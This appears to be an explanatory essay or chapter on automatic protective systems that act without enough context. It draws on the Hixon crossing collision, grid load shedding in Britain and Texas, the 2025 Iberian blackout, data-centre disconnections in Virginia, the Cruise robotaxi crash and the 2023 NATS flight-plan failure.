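Automatic level crossings warn road users that a train is coming, but the warning protects only those who can get clear in the time it allows. A collision at Hixon in Staffordshire, England, on 6 January 1968 showed this limit. The Ministry of Transport's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the Accident at Hixon Level Crossing* (1968) gives enough measurements to work through the case.

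The crossing had automatic half-barriers, which close only the near side of the road. An approaching train pressed a treadle 1,000 yards away. Lights flashed and bells rang for 8 seconds, the barriers took 8 seconds to come down, and the fastest permitted train arrived 8 seconds after that. No railway signal protected the crossing. At the line's maximum speed of 85 miles an hour, a 400-ton train needed 1,520 yards to stop, so a fast train could not stop before the crossing once the warning had begun.

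A vehicle of length *L* travelling at speed *v* needs (*L* + *w*) ÷ *v* seconds to clear a crossing of width *w*. It can safely start to cross at any moment only if that time is no longer than the warning. At Hixon, *w* was 30 feet, measured from the nearest barrier to the furthest rail. The transporter that arrived on 6 January was 148 feet (45 metres) long, with a tractor at each end, and carried a 120-ton electrical transformer.

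| Vehicle | Speed (miles an hour) | Time to clear 30 feet plus its own length |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 14 feet long | 20 | 1.5 seconds |
| Transporter, at its speed on the approach | 4 | 30 seconds |
| Transporter, at its speed on the crossing | 2 | 61 seconds |

The transporter would have needed to travel at a little over 5 miles an hour to clear the crossing in 24 seconds. The inquiry put the figure above 6, which leaves some margin. The driver had slowed to 2 miles an hour so that the crew could check the clearance under the overhead wires. The train, an express with about 300 passengers, was travelling at about 75 miles an hour, so the warning lasted about 27 seconds, less than half the time the transporter needed. Both tractor drivers accelerated when they saw the train, although this carried the rear driver towards its path. The train struck the last seven or eight feet of the transformer.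 Eleven people died and 45 were injured.

The designers had good reasons for a short warning. Gates worked by a keeper closed the road for at least three or four minutes for each passenger train. Officials also expected drivers to start weaving around the half-barriers if they had to wait, and to learn not to try if the train came promptly. Automatic crossings had caused only three casualties between 1961 and 1967. About 870 vehicles a day used the crossing at Hixon, and the timing suited nearly all of them. Giving every vehicle 61 seconds would have meant moving the treadles back to about 2,500 yards and making all drivers wait longer.

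The railway had withdrawn the crossing's attendant in July 1967, six months before the accident. The road was long and straight and the country flat, so an attendant would have seen the transporter coming at walking pace behind a police car. That would have helped only if the attendant could also stop the train. At many older crossings the gates and signals were interlocked, so a keeper could clear the signals for a train only after shutting the gates across the road. The transporter would have blocked the gates, and the signals would have stayed at danger even if the keeper had not been paying attention. But in 1966, 514 of Britain's 2,500 or so public crossings had keepers and no interlocking. A keeper at one of those would have needed another way to stop the express.

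The designers of the automatic crossing relied on drivers to report slow vehicles. A notice at the crossing told anyone with an exceptional load to telephone the signalman first. None of the five crew members or the two police officers escorting them took in the notice. The leading driver, B. H. Groves, told the inquiry he had thought some mechanism would set the signals to stop the train while his load was on the crossing, but the crossing had no way to detect the load.

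The inquiry found that the real cause was "ignorance, born of lack of imagination and foresight". It placed the main responsibility on the directors of the haulage company, Robert Wynn and Sons, who had not warned their drivers after one of the company's vehicles was in a near-accident at another automatic crossing in November 1966. British Railways wrote to the company about that incident, but the letter left out the telephone rule, as Commercial Motor's *Hixon crash report* recounts. The inquiry thought that including the rule would in all probability have prevented the collision. The Ministry of Transport knew the timing of the barriers and had prescribed the transporter's route. Its route planners had briefly considered whether to mention automatic crossings to hauliers, but decided the hazard was obvious.

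Several organisations could have compared, on paper and days before the journey, the length of the load with the length of the warning. Relying on a driver to notice a sign while steering 162 tons was a much weaker safeguard.

### Britain, August 2019: cutting off areas

A power cut can harm people far from the equipment, depending on what they were using the electricity for. Load shedding, which deliberately cuts off some users to save the rest of the grid, therefore requires knowing what those users need the electricity for, and electrical readings don't show this.

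At 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in England. A wind farm, many small generators and part of a gas-fired power station stopped supplying power, and the loss exceeded the grid's reserves. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 50 hertz, and if it falls far enough, the whole grid can shut down. As a last defence, relays in the local networks measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers when it falls to preset values. In England and Wales, the first stage is meant to remove 5% of demand at 48.8 hertz, and nine stages together remove 60% by 47.8 hertz.

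Only the first stage operated that day. It cut off 1.15 million customers, according to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the energy regulator. The frequency was back above 48.8 hertz within 200 milliseconds, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes. The relays protected the grid as their designers intended.

The relays measured only the frequency, and the engineers who installed them had already chosen which areas each one would cut off. A relay on the line to a hospital responds to 48.8 hertz in the same way as one on the line to a row of warehouses. The areas that lost power contained two hospitals, Newcastle airport, a water treatment works and the supply to a railway line on Merseyside. The hospitals' own generators started automatically. Some water pumps failed to switch to backup power, and about 3,000 customers had low water pressure.

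The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government, the regulator and industry, found that the grid's rules did not require network companies to protect essential services and that there was no agreed definition of an essential service. Ofgem considered it generally unfeasible to spare individual sites, because the relays disconnect whole areas, and it put the main responsibility on hospitals and others to maintain backup supplies. That is reasonable, but Ofgem also found that some network companies considered what an area contained more carefully than others did before placing it in the first stage of disconnection, so some protection was possible with the equipment they already had.

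The relays also disconnected some of the businesses that the grid operator was paying to provide backup power. The local networks shed 892 megawatts, but demand on the national transmission system fell by only about 350 megawatts, most likely because the relays cut off small generators along with the homes and shops around them.

### Trains that needed a technician

Train software, not load shedding, caused the worst disruption that afternoon. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) traces it to two related classes of train, built by Siemens and run by Govia Thameslink Railway. The overhead wires stayed live, but the frequency was below 49 hertz for about 33 seconds. Within 200 milliseconds of the drop, the software on 29 trains disconnected the motors and would not let the trains draw power again until somebody reset it.

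Drivers reset 7 of the trains. The other 22 needed a technician to plug in a laptop. The company first sent 18 technicians, too few for that many trains, and some trains had stopped in places hard to reach. Passengers had to leave 30 trains, including at least one stuck behind the others, and the railway cancelled 371 services completely and 220 in part.

The 7 trains and the 22 ran different versions of the software. In the older version, a driver could clear any such lockout by restarting the train from its battery. Siemens had realised that this was dangerous, because drivers restarted trains for many harmless reasons, and one who did not know that a component was damaged might send power back into it and start a fire. The new version therefore allowed only technicians to clear the lockout after certain faults, and Siemens included low supply frequency among them.

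Low frequency should not have been on the list of faults that required a technician. As the rail regulator understood it, the motors had to disconnect because at the wrong frequency they might interfere with signalling circuits, and that danger ended as soon as the frequency recovered. Most of the other faults on the list would affect one train at a time, so one technician would be enough, but a change in the grid's frequency reaches every train at once. The rule did not account for the number of other trains stopping, the number of technicians on duty, or the passengers on board. Siemens accepted that a brief drop in frequency should not have required a technician.

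Leaving the decision to restart to the drivers would not always have been safe. On 9 August, a driver who learned by radio that the grid had recovered would have had good reason to restart. But after an electrical fault on the train, the same driver might not have known that restarting was dangerous, which is why Siemens changed the software. Low frequency required neither a driver nor a technician, because the original design let the motors restart by themselves once the frequency rose above 49.5 hertz, using a measurement the train already had.

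### Texas, February 2021: people without the information

The British relays had to act in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to compare a hospital's need for power with a warehouse's. In Texas, people gave the orders, and the emergency lasted for days.

During a severe freeze in February 2021, the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation out of service for more than two days. This was nearly half of the grid's record winter demand, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America. ERCOT ordered the companies that run the power lines to disconnect up to 20,000 megawatts of demand. American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* reports that more than 4.5 million people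 lost power, some for as long as four days.

Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and the plants that produce and process the gas run partly on electricity. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) reported preliminary findings that most of the gas facilities it surveyed had no protection from load shedding, because nobody had identified them as critical users. Some of the power cuts therefore reduced the gas supply when power stations badly needed it. MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary by a Minnesota utilities association, adds that ERCOT had not anticipated this.

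The size of the effect is unknown. FERC wrote only that load shedding "partially contributed" to the fall in gas production. The cold was also cutting power to gas facilities, and because so many of them were missing from the utilities' records, investigators could not separate the two causes afterwards. The loop worsened an existing shortage, so the Texas blackout should not be blamed on it.

The case does help answer another question, whether an automatic system is missing a person or a piece of information. A person in a control room who has to shed 50 megawatts can choose between circuits. But if the records show only the megawatts, the person cannot tell from them which circuit feeds a gas plant and which feeds shops. In the notation used earlier, replacing the relay with a person changes the rule *f* but not the readings *y*.

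Somebody had to record beforehand which circuits supplied the gas plants. An experienced operator might have remembered that gas plants need electricity, but would not have known from this alone which circuits the plants were on. Unlike a relay, an operator can phone customers, but nobody can phone every customer on hundreds of circuits during an emergency. Once the information was in the records, a simple program could have used it as well as a person could.

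An attendant at Hixon might have prevented the collision, because they could have seen the transporter from the roadside. A signalman 10 miles away with only the crossing's indicator lamps would have had no more information than the barriers received. In both cases the information mattered more than whether a person or a machine received it, although a person on the spot is often the cheapest way to get it.

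### Critical-user lists

A critical-user list records which customers a network should cut off last, or not at all. It puts facts about how customers use the supply into the controller's rule in advance, so the relay needs no new sensor. Its usefulness depends on how precisely the equipment can select which customers to disconnect.

Suppose a network consists of 100 areas with equal demand, its relays must be able to cut off 60 of them in the worst case, and 60 critical sites are scattered among the areas at random. The chance that a particular area contains no critical site is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%, so only about 55 areas contain none. The network company therefore cannot guarantee that it will spare every critical site if it has to shed 60% of demand. But the first stage needs only 5 areas, and the company can easily find that many without critical sites. Ranking the areas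 so that these are cut off first protects critical sites in a mild emergency like Britain's in 2019. This is roughly what Ofgem asked for when it told network companies to consider how to avoid such sites in the early stages.

Separate switches for individual sites would allow a finer choice, but they cost money. Adding users to the list leaves fewer areas to cut. With 100 scattered sites instead of 60, only about 37 of the 100 areas would have none.

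Someone also has to decide what "critical" means. A hospital matters because of its patients, while a gas plant in Texas and British businesses contracted to supply backup power mattered because the grid depended on them. An official who compiles a list by thinking about vulnerable people will probably include the hospital and omit the others. Uses also change, so a complete list can become wrong even if the network stays the same. For these reasons, and because storms can bring down any line, being on the list does not remove the need for a generator on site.

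### Warnings and lockouts

A list works for fixed sites, but people in a river or on a level crossing come and go, so the usual remedy is to warn them before the controller acts. The time between the warning and the arrival of the danger must be at least as long as they need to get clear. That time includes both the interval between the warning and the controller's action and the interval between that action and the arrival of the danger.

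Suppose that water from a dam reaches a sandbar three minutes after the gate moves, and an angler needs five minutes to wade ashore and climb the bank. The siren must then sound at least two minutes before the gate moves. This is easy to arrange for a planned release, but when a gate opens by accident, as at Cleveland Dam, nobody can sound the siren in advance, so *d* is zero. The remaining options are to lengthen *a* or shorten *n*. Better paths and clear signs shorten *n*. Opening the gate gradually, as in the gravel-bar example, lengthens *a*, but if only a few lines in the control program slow the gate, a programming error can stop them from working. A physical limit on the gate's speed would still work, though it might also prevent operators from opening the gate quickly in a flood.

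The staff who worried about annoying the public had a reasonable concern, because anglers would soon ignore a siren that sounded at every routine gate adjustment. Metro Vancouver now reserves its alarms on the Capilano River for emergencies at the dam, so a siren has one clear meaning. The river can still rise without an alarm during heavy rain or snowmelt, and people have to follow the weather forecast for that.

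Lockouts are more dependable than warnings because they don't rely on anyone hearing, understanding or running. According to New West Record's *Metro blames fatal dam disaster on human error*, WorkSafeBC ordered Metro Vancouver after the 2002 release to adopt a written lockout policy to stop the spillway from opening by accident. But on 1 October 2020, the gate could still sink during maintenance while the lake was high enough to pour over it.

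An ordinary lockout also depends on knowing that somebody is in danger. Workers can report that they are entering a river channel, but anglers do not sign in. When Metro Vancouver prepared to test the gate again in early 2021, it planned to keep the lake below the level of the gate throughout the test. Raising or lowering the gate would then release no water, whether or not anyone was in the river.

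## Protective actions that are correct locally and harmful for the whole system

A relay that protects a solar farm measures the voltage at the farm's terminals and disconnects the farm if the voltage gets too high. This is right for the farm, because high voltage can destroy its equipment. Whether it is right for the grid depends on conditions elsewhere, which the relay doesn't measure. Other plants ordinarily make up for the loss of one farm, but when voltage is high across a whole region, losing one farm can raise it further and cause the next to disconnect.

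The relay gets the same reading *y* on both days, so its rule *f* gives the same command. Most equipment can withstand an abnormal voltage for a short time, so a better rule is often to wait and trip only if the voltage does not recover. Engineers call this ride-through. But it puts the owner's equipment at extra risk while most of the benefit goes to other users of the grid, so owners have little reason to choose it unless they are required to.

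### Voltage, reactive power and power factor

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through equipment. A grid's frequency is nearly the same everywhere, but its voltage varies from place to place, so operators control it region by region. They often express it "per unit", as a fraction of the normal value, so 440 kilovolts (kV) on a 400-kV line is 1.10 per unit.

On an alternating-current grid, voltage and current swing back and forth, 50 times a second in Europe. When they swing in step, all the power does useful work, such as heating a kettle. This is active power, measured in megawatts (MW). Coils and capacitors put the current out of step with the voltage. Some energy then flows into them and back out during every cycle without doing work. Engineers call this exchange reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). By convention, a capacitor supplies reactive power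 and a coil absorbs it.

Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long power line always supplies some reactive power, like a capacitor, but it also absorbs more as its current grows, like a coil. A lightly loaded grid therefore tends to have a high voltage. Operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

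A plant that generates active power *P* and exchanges reactive power *Q* has a power factor of *P* ÷ √(*P*² + *Q*²). At a power factor of 1, it exchanges no reactive power. At 0.98, *Q* is 0.203 × *P*, so a plant that generates 100 MW can absorb about 20 Mvar.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Shortly after 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes this as the first overvoltage blackout on the European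 system. The panel found several interacting causes and no single root cause.

In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage oscillated across the peninsula. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports to France and reconnecting power lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW.

This cut raised the voltage further because Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to run at a fixed power factor. A plant in this mode absorbs reactive power in proportion to its own output, regardless of the voltage. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute working for the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, gives the range of required power factors as 0.98 to 1. At 0.98, a cut of 500 MW removes about 100 Mvar of absorption when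 the grid needs more.

Three groups of trips followed within about 20 seconds. The last column of the table gives the reactive power absorption lost in these trips, assuming every plant was running at a power factor of 0.98.

| Time | Location | Generation lost (MW) | Absorption lost (Mvar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 | 72 |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 | 148 |
| 12:33:17 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 | 188 |

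For Badajoz, the calculation is 727 × 0.203 ≈ 148. These are upper limits, since a plant with a power factor closer to 1 absorbed less. Smaller plants also tripped, and Spain lost more than 2,500 MW of generation in 78 seconds. At 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid began to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected two seconds later, and the last link to France, a direct-current line, failed at 12:33:24.

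At Granada, the relay tripped while the grid voltage was still normal. Modern Power Systems, summarising the panel's earlier factual report, puts it at 417.9 kV, below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. But the relay measured voltage on the 220 kV side of a transformer between the grid and the plants. Such transformers usually have a tap changer, which adjusts their ratio to hold the voltage steady on the lower side. Tap changers act after a delay to avoid constant switching. EPRI thinks the grid voltage probably rose too fast for them, in some places by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, so the voltage on the lower side became too high first.

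### How one trip causes the next

When a plant trips, the voltage rises because the plant stops absorbing reactive power and the lines that carried its output become more lightly loaded. The higher voltage can then trip more plants, which raises the voltage further.

This chain continues only if each trip raises the voltage enough to reach the next farm's trip threshold. In an invented example, ten solar farms each generate 200 MW at a power factor of 0.98, so each absorbs about 40 Mvar. Suppose that losing 40 Mvar of absorption raises the voltage by 1 kV, and that the farms' trip thresholds start at 436 kV and rise in steps of 0.8 kV. When the voltage reaches 436 kV, the first farm trips and the voltage rises to 437 kV. This is above the second farm's threshold of 436.8 kV, so that farm trips too, and the chain runs through all ten farms and ends at 446 kV. If the thresholds were 1.2 kV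 apart, the second farm would trip only at 437.2 kV, and the chain would stop after the first farm.

Now suppose the farms control the voltage, each absorbing an extra 3 Mvar for every kilovolt of rise. After the first farm trips, the other nine absorb 27 Mvar more per kilovolt, so the voltage rises by only 40 ÷ (40 + 27) ≈ 0.6 kV. It settles at 436.6 kV, below the second farm's threshold of 436.8 kV. Only one farm trips, although the relays have the same settings as before and still receive no information about each other.

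Spain's renewable plants could have helped in this way but were not required to, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had identified the gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a new rule.

A wide margin between the highest normal voltage and the tripping voltage also helps prevent a chain of trips, and Spain's margin was very narrow. Spanish rules let the 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The guaranteed margin was therefore zero or 5 kV. Under the usual European limit of 420 kV, it would have been 15 or 20 kV. Many owners set their plants to tolerate more than the required minimum. EPRI (2025) gives a typical trip setting for wind and solar plants at this voltage level as about 1.11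 per unit (444 kV) for one second, which is only 9 kV above the Spanish limit.

### Why load shedding could not stop it

Both countries had automatic load shedding, and the panel found that it worked as designed. Its relays respond to falling frequency. By the time the frequency fell far enough to trigger them on 28 April, the high voltage had already tripped a large amount of generation and was tripping more.

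Cutting demand helps restore its balance with supply, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. EPRI thinks load shedding may have made the overvoltage worse. A relay that disconnects a district can also cut off critical users, as happened in Britain in 2019, and any solar panels supplying power. The panel recommended schemes that detect when a circuit is supplying power and leave it connected, and defence plans that respond to fast changes in voltage.

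Europe's scale for grading grid incidents is also designed for slower problems. It counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. Spain's voltage was above 1.1 per unit for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's final report posted on the blog gruizlegal (2026). This did not count as a violation in Spain, even though high voltage caused the blackout.

### Switching by hand was too slow

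Some of the harm came from too little automation. Spain's operators connected and disconnected shunt reactors by hand, and had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was temporarily low. At 12:32, about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was in use, and the operators had little more than a minute to connect the rest.

The operators had also manually switched equipment, mostly reactors and power lines, more than a hundred times that morning, by EPRI's count. EPRI warns that so many manual actions can make it harder to keep track of the situation. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors.

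An automatic reactor switch would have had no more context than the relays on the solar farms, because it would also have measured the voltage in only one place. But connecting a reactor when the voltage is high lowers the voltage nearby, whereas tripping a solar farm raises it. A controller that uses only local readings can therefore help the whole system if its response to a disturbance makes the disturbance smaller.

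Accounts differ on how much the reactors could have achieved, and both sides have an interest in the answer. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors worked correctly and that such devices cannot replace the continuous voltage control that certain generators were required to provide. EPRI's study for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations, puts more weight on the lack of automatic equipment. The panel's findings support part of each account. Several large conventional generators reached their required reactive output less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for falling short.

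### Settings that broke the rules and settings that followed them

Some relays violated requirements by tripping their plants at voltages below the legal minimum, or by tripping immediately when a short delay would have let a spike pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips did not comply, and that some relays took their measurements away from the point where the plant joined the grid. Inspections and penalties can deal with faults like these.

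Other equipment followed the rules and still made the collapse worse. Solar farms running at a fixed power factor were doing what Spanish law required. A generator that had to stay connected only up to 435 kV could trip at 436 kV and still comply. Small rooftop solar systems also tripped as the voltage rose, and neither the transmission operator nor the local network operators could monitor most of them. Enforcing the existing rules perfectly would not have changed any of this, so the panel also recommended new ones, including requirements that generators control voltage wherever possible and that small solar systems stay connected during periods of high voltage.

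Nobody can work out how much of the lost generation belongs in each group. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* quotes the panel as explaining that the cause of some trips is unknown because the owners had no fault recordings. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, even with many plants poorly configured.

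### Virginia, July 2024: three dips in a minute

Equipment that consumes power can cause a similar problem. On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia that were drawing about 1,500 MW left the grid at almost the same time. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centres' own controls had moved them to backup power, and that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of them.

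The incident began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. Relays tripped the line and then reconnected it automatically, as they usually do, because many faults disappear within seconds. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit. With three attempts from each end of the line, the area had six faults in 82 seconds. The relays cleared every one within 66 milliseconds, but during each fault the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

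A data centre rides out a voltage dip on an uninterruptible power supply, usually a set of batteries, and normally returns to the grid soon afterwards. Many of these data centres also counted the dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, switched to backup power until someone reconnected them by hand. NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". The rule presumably protects the data centre from a supply that is about to fail.

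About 1,260 MW left the grid when the third dip came, 15.9 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. According to NERC's timings, no 60-second period contained more than four dips, so a counter set to five would not have acted. Longer pauses between the reconnection attempts would also have avoided the problem. Either change has drawbacks, but nobody could weigh them without knowing both the utility's timing and the data centres' counting rule.

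Nobody lost power that evening. The voltage rose to 1.07 per unit, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitors. NERC was concerned about the size of the event because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not for the loss of so much demand at once.

### Identical settings

Similar settings can turn many small, harmless reactions into one large one. Suppose that 100 data centres use 15 MW each, and that each disconnects from the grid on 1 dip in 100. If they do so independently, the average loss per dip is 15 MW, and the chance that more than five disconnect together is about 1 in 2,000. If they all have the same settings and experience the same dip, the average loss is still 15 MW, but on 1 dip in 100 they all disconnect together and the grid loses 1,500 MW.

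Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the industry reached its present position roughly this way, as companies copied reference designs from one campus to the next. No individual setting was wrong, because switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing and avoids the large cost of losing its computers. Britain's trains had the same weakness in 2019, when one dip in grid frequency stopped 29 of them.

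Varying the settings would help only up to a point, as the ten solar farms show, because thresholds spread over too narrow a range still allow a chain reaction. Virginia had a chain reaction on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, which runs the grid there and in much of the eastern United States. After a line failed, data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage so much that a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, switched as well. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of these preliminary figures. Its operators restored the balance between generation and demand within nine minutes.

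### What NERC has asked for

In its review of the 2024 event, NERC asked grid companies to study how much demand a fault could remove, to consider data centres when they set automatic reconnection, and to agree on how quickly large users may return to the grid. It then issued formal recommendations in September 2025. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) shows from the replies that companies generally lacked adequate procedures.

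That document, an alert of 4 May 2026, set out seven "essential actions". They include coordinating data centres' protection with the grid's and installing fault recorders, according to EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*. Despite the name, companies had to answer NERC's questions but faced no penalty for failing to carry out the actions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

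Binding rules have come more slowly. Texas approved ride-through requirements in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). The same month, FERC ordered NERC to submit national standards by the end of the year. The proposed standards passed their final ballot in October and would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100 kV (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

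PJM expects this first set of national standards to leave out minimum ride-through requirements, which should follow in 2027. Until then, outside Texas, whether a data centre stays connected through a brief dip depends largely on its owner and the terms its local grid company imposes.

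## When stopping, shutting down or asking for help is not safe

The data centres that disconnected from Virginia's grid in 2024 switched to backup power and stayed on it until somebody reconnected them by hand. For a data centre, running on backup power is a safe state, the condition designers choose for a system when it detects a fault or cannot determine what to do. A system in a safe state is usually stopped, closed or disconnected. Safe states seem to be a general answer to missing context, because a controller without enough information to act can wait in one until somebody resolves the problem.

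For some equipment, engineers can choose a safe valve position in advance because the same position is right in nearly every situation where the power might fail. On a burner, a spring shuts the fuel valve when the power fails, because a burner without fuel only goes cold. On an emergency cooling line, the spring opens the valve instead.

A safe state is harder to choose when a controller enters it because it cannot distinguish between several possible situations. The controller responds the same way in all of them, so the state is safe only if it is acceptable in every one. Stopping a train is acceptable almost anywhere, but passengers in a smoke-filled tunnel are better off if the train continues to the next station. Near Fort Totten in 2009, Train 214 lost its speed command and stopped, as it was designed to do, and the train behind ran into it.

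No state of a piece of infrastructure is safe in every situation. Shutting it down can hurt people who depend on what it supplies, and much of it occupies space that other people need, so leaving it where it stands can hurt them too. Asking a person for help does not avoid the problem, because the machine has to be in some state while it waits for the answer, and it is usually stopped.

### Cruise, October 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

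On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then, as a safety manoeuvre, drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the car, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent's review (2024) reconstructs the crash to fractions of a second.

The Cruise car was crossing a junction beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman walking against the signal passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

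The car's next action depended on where its software placed the impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but after a side collision it would move to the outermost lane, away from traffic, and stop there. To determine which type of collision had occurred, the software checked where it had last tracked the object the car hit. The woman was lying on the road with only her raised leg in view of the laser sensors, so the tracking data placed her beside the car.

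| Seconds after impact | What the car detected | What its software inferred | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Something in the road ahead | An obstacle, no longer identified as a pedestrian | Braked and steered slightly right |
| 0 | A collision | An impact on the side of the car | Kept braking, and ran over the woman |
| 1.78 | Its own speed, now zero | Not an acceptable place to stop | Set off again at 1.83 seconds and reached 7.7 miles an hour |
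| 3.8 | A wheel slipping | A loss of grip | Kept going |
| 5.8 | A rear wheel out of step with the others | A fault in the car | Began to stop, and came to rest at 8.8 seconds |

The third row contains a second error. The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the response to a side collision should have kept it there. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the position.

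The car finally stopped because the woman's body held back a wheel and the software treated the mismatch between wheels as a fault, not because it recognised a person. If it had not detected a fault, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Cruise ranked its fallbacks in five "degraded states" by how much driving ability a car had left. A car with a harmless fault carried on until the end of its shift, one with a more serious fault pulled over, and one that had lost its main driving functions stopped in its lane. None of the five levels took account of a person near or under the car.

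The car was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the risk need not be minimal. The standard that defines the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping at the side of the road usually reduces that risk more than stopping in traffic, but this car had to drive over somebody to get there.

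The car's inputs contained some of the missing information. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car had also tracked her as a pedestrian for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. In the notation used earlier, the readings *y* differed from those of an ordinary side collision, so a better rule *f* could have responded to the difference.

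Recognising a person under a car is difficult, but a car could follow a simpler rule and stay still after hitting anything that might be a person until somebody has looked. Like the gate that opens in steps, it would allow for the person without detecting her. Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind, and the follow-up paper *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver on board could also have prevented the dragging. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving.

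San Francisco officials and residents had criticised Cruise for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. But collisions with pedestrians are rare, so blocking one lane for a minute after each of them would have added very little to congestion. Cruise later updated the software and recalled its cars. The woman survived with severe injuries.

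### Britain, August 2023: one flight plan halts two systems

Asking for help would probably have worked in San Francisco because one car needed one answer and was already connected to people who could give it. When Britain's flight-planning system shut itself down on 28 August 2023, the people who could restart it took hours to find the right answer. An independent panel explains why in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the CAA, the country's aviation regulator.

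Airlines file a plan for each flight that lists its waypoints, the named positions along its route. The plan that caused the trouble, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, complied fully with international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added waypoints as usual and sent the longer list to NATS, the company that controls aircraft over Britain.

The NATS software had to find the part of the route inside British airspace. It identified the entry point and then searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates were waypoints that Eurocontrol had added, so the software correctly rejected them. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same place and so calculated that the flight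 would leave British airspace long before entering it.

An impossible route can be a sign of corrupt data, and air traffic controllers base their decisions on this data. The software therefore disconnected itself from the controllers' system, as its designers intended. The backup took over, received the same plan, reached the same result and disconnected itself too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same program, so it was no more independent than the monitor regulator in Lawrence.

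NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate names, and its design document required the software to cope with them, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when it wrote the code. Correcting this programming error would have prevented the failure. The halt still deserves separate attention, because another unexpected flight plan could also have triggered it.

On a busy day the software processed about 800 flight plans an hour, while staff could enter about 60 by hand. From 11 a.m. NATS limited flights in British airspace to 360 an hour, and by 1 p.m. it had cut the limit to 30. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, some for days, and the panel puts the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

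#### The case for halting

Nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the failure. The halt kept wrong data away from controllers, as intended, and being stranded at an airport is far less dangerous than flying in an aircraft whose position the controller has wrong.

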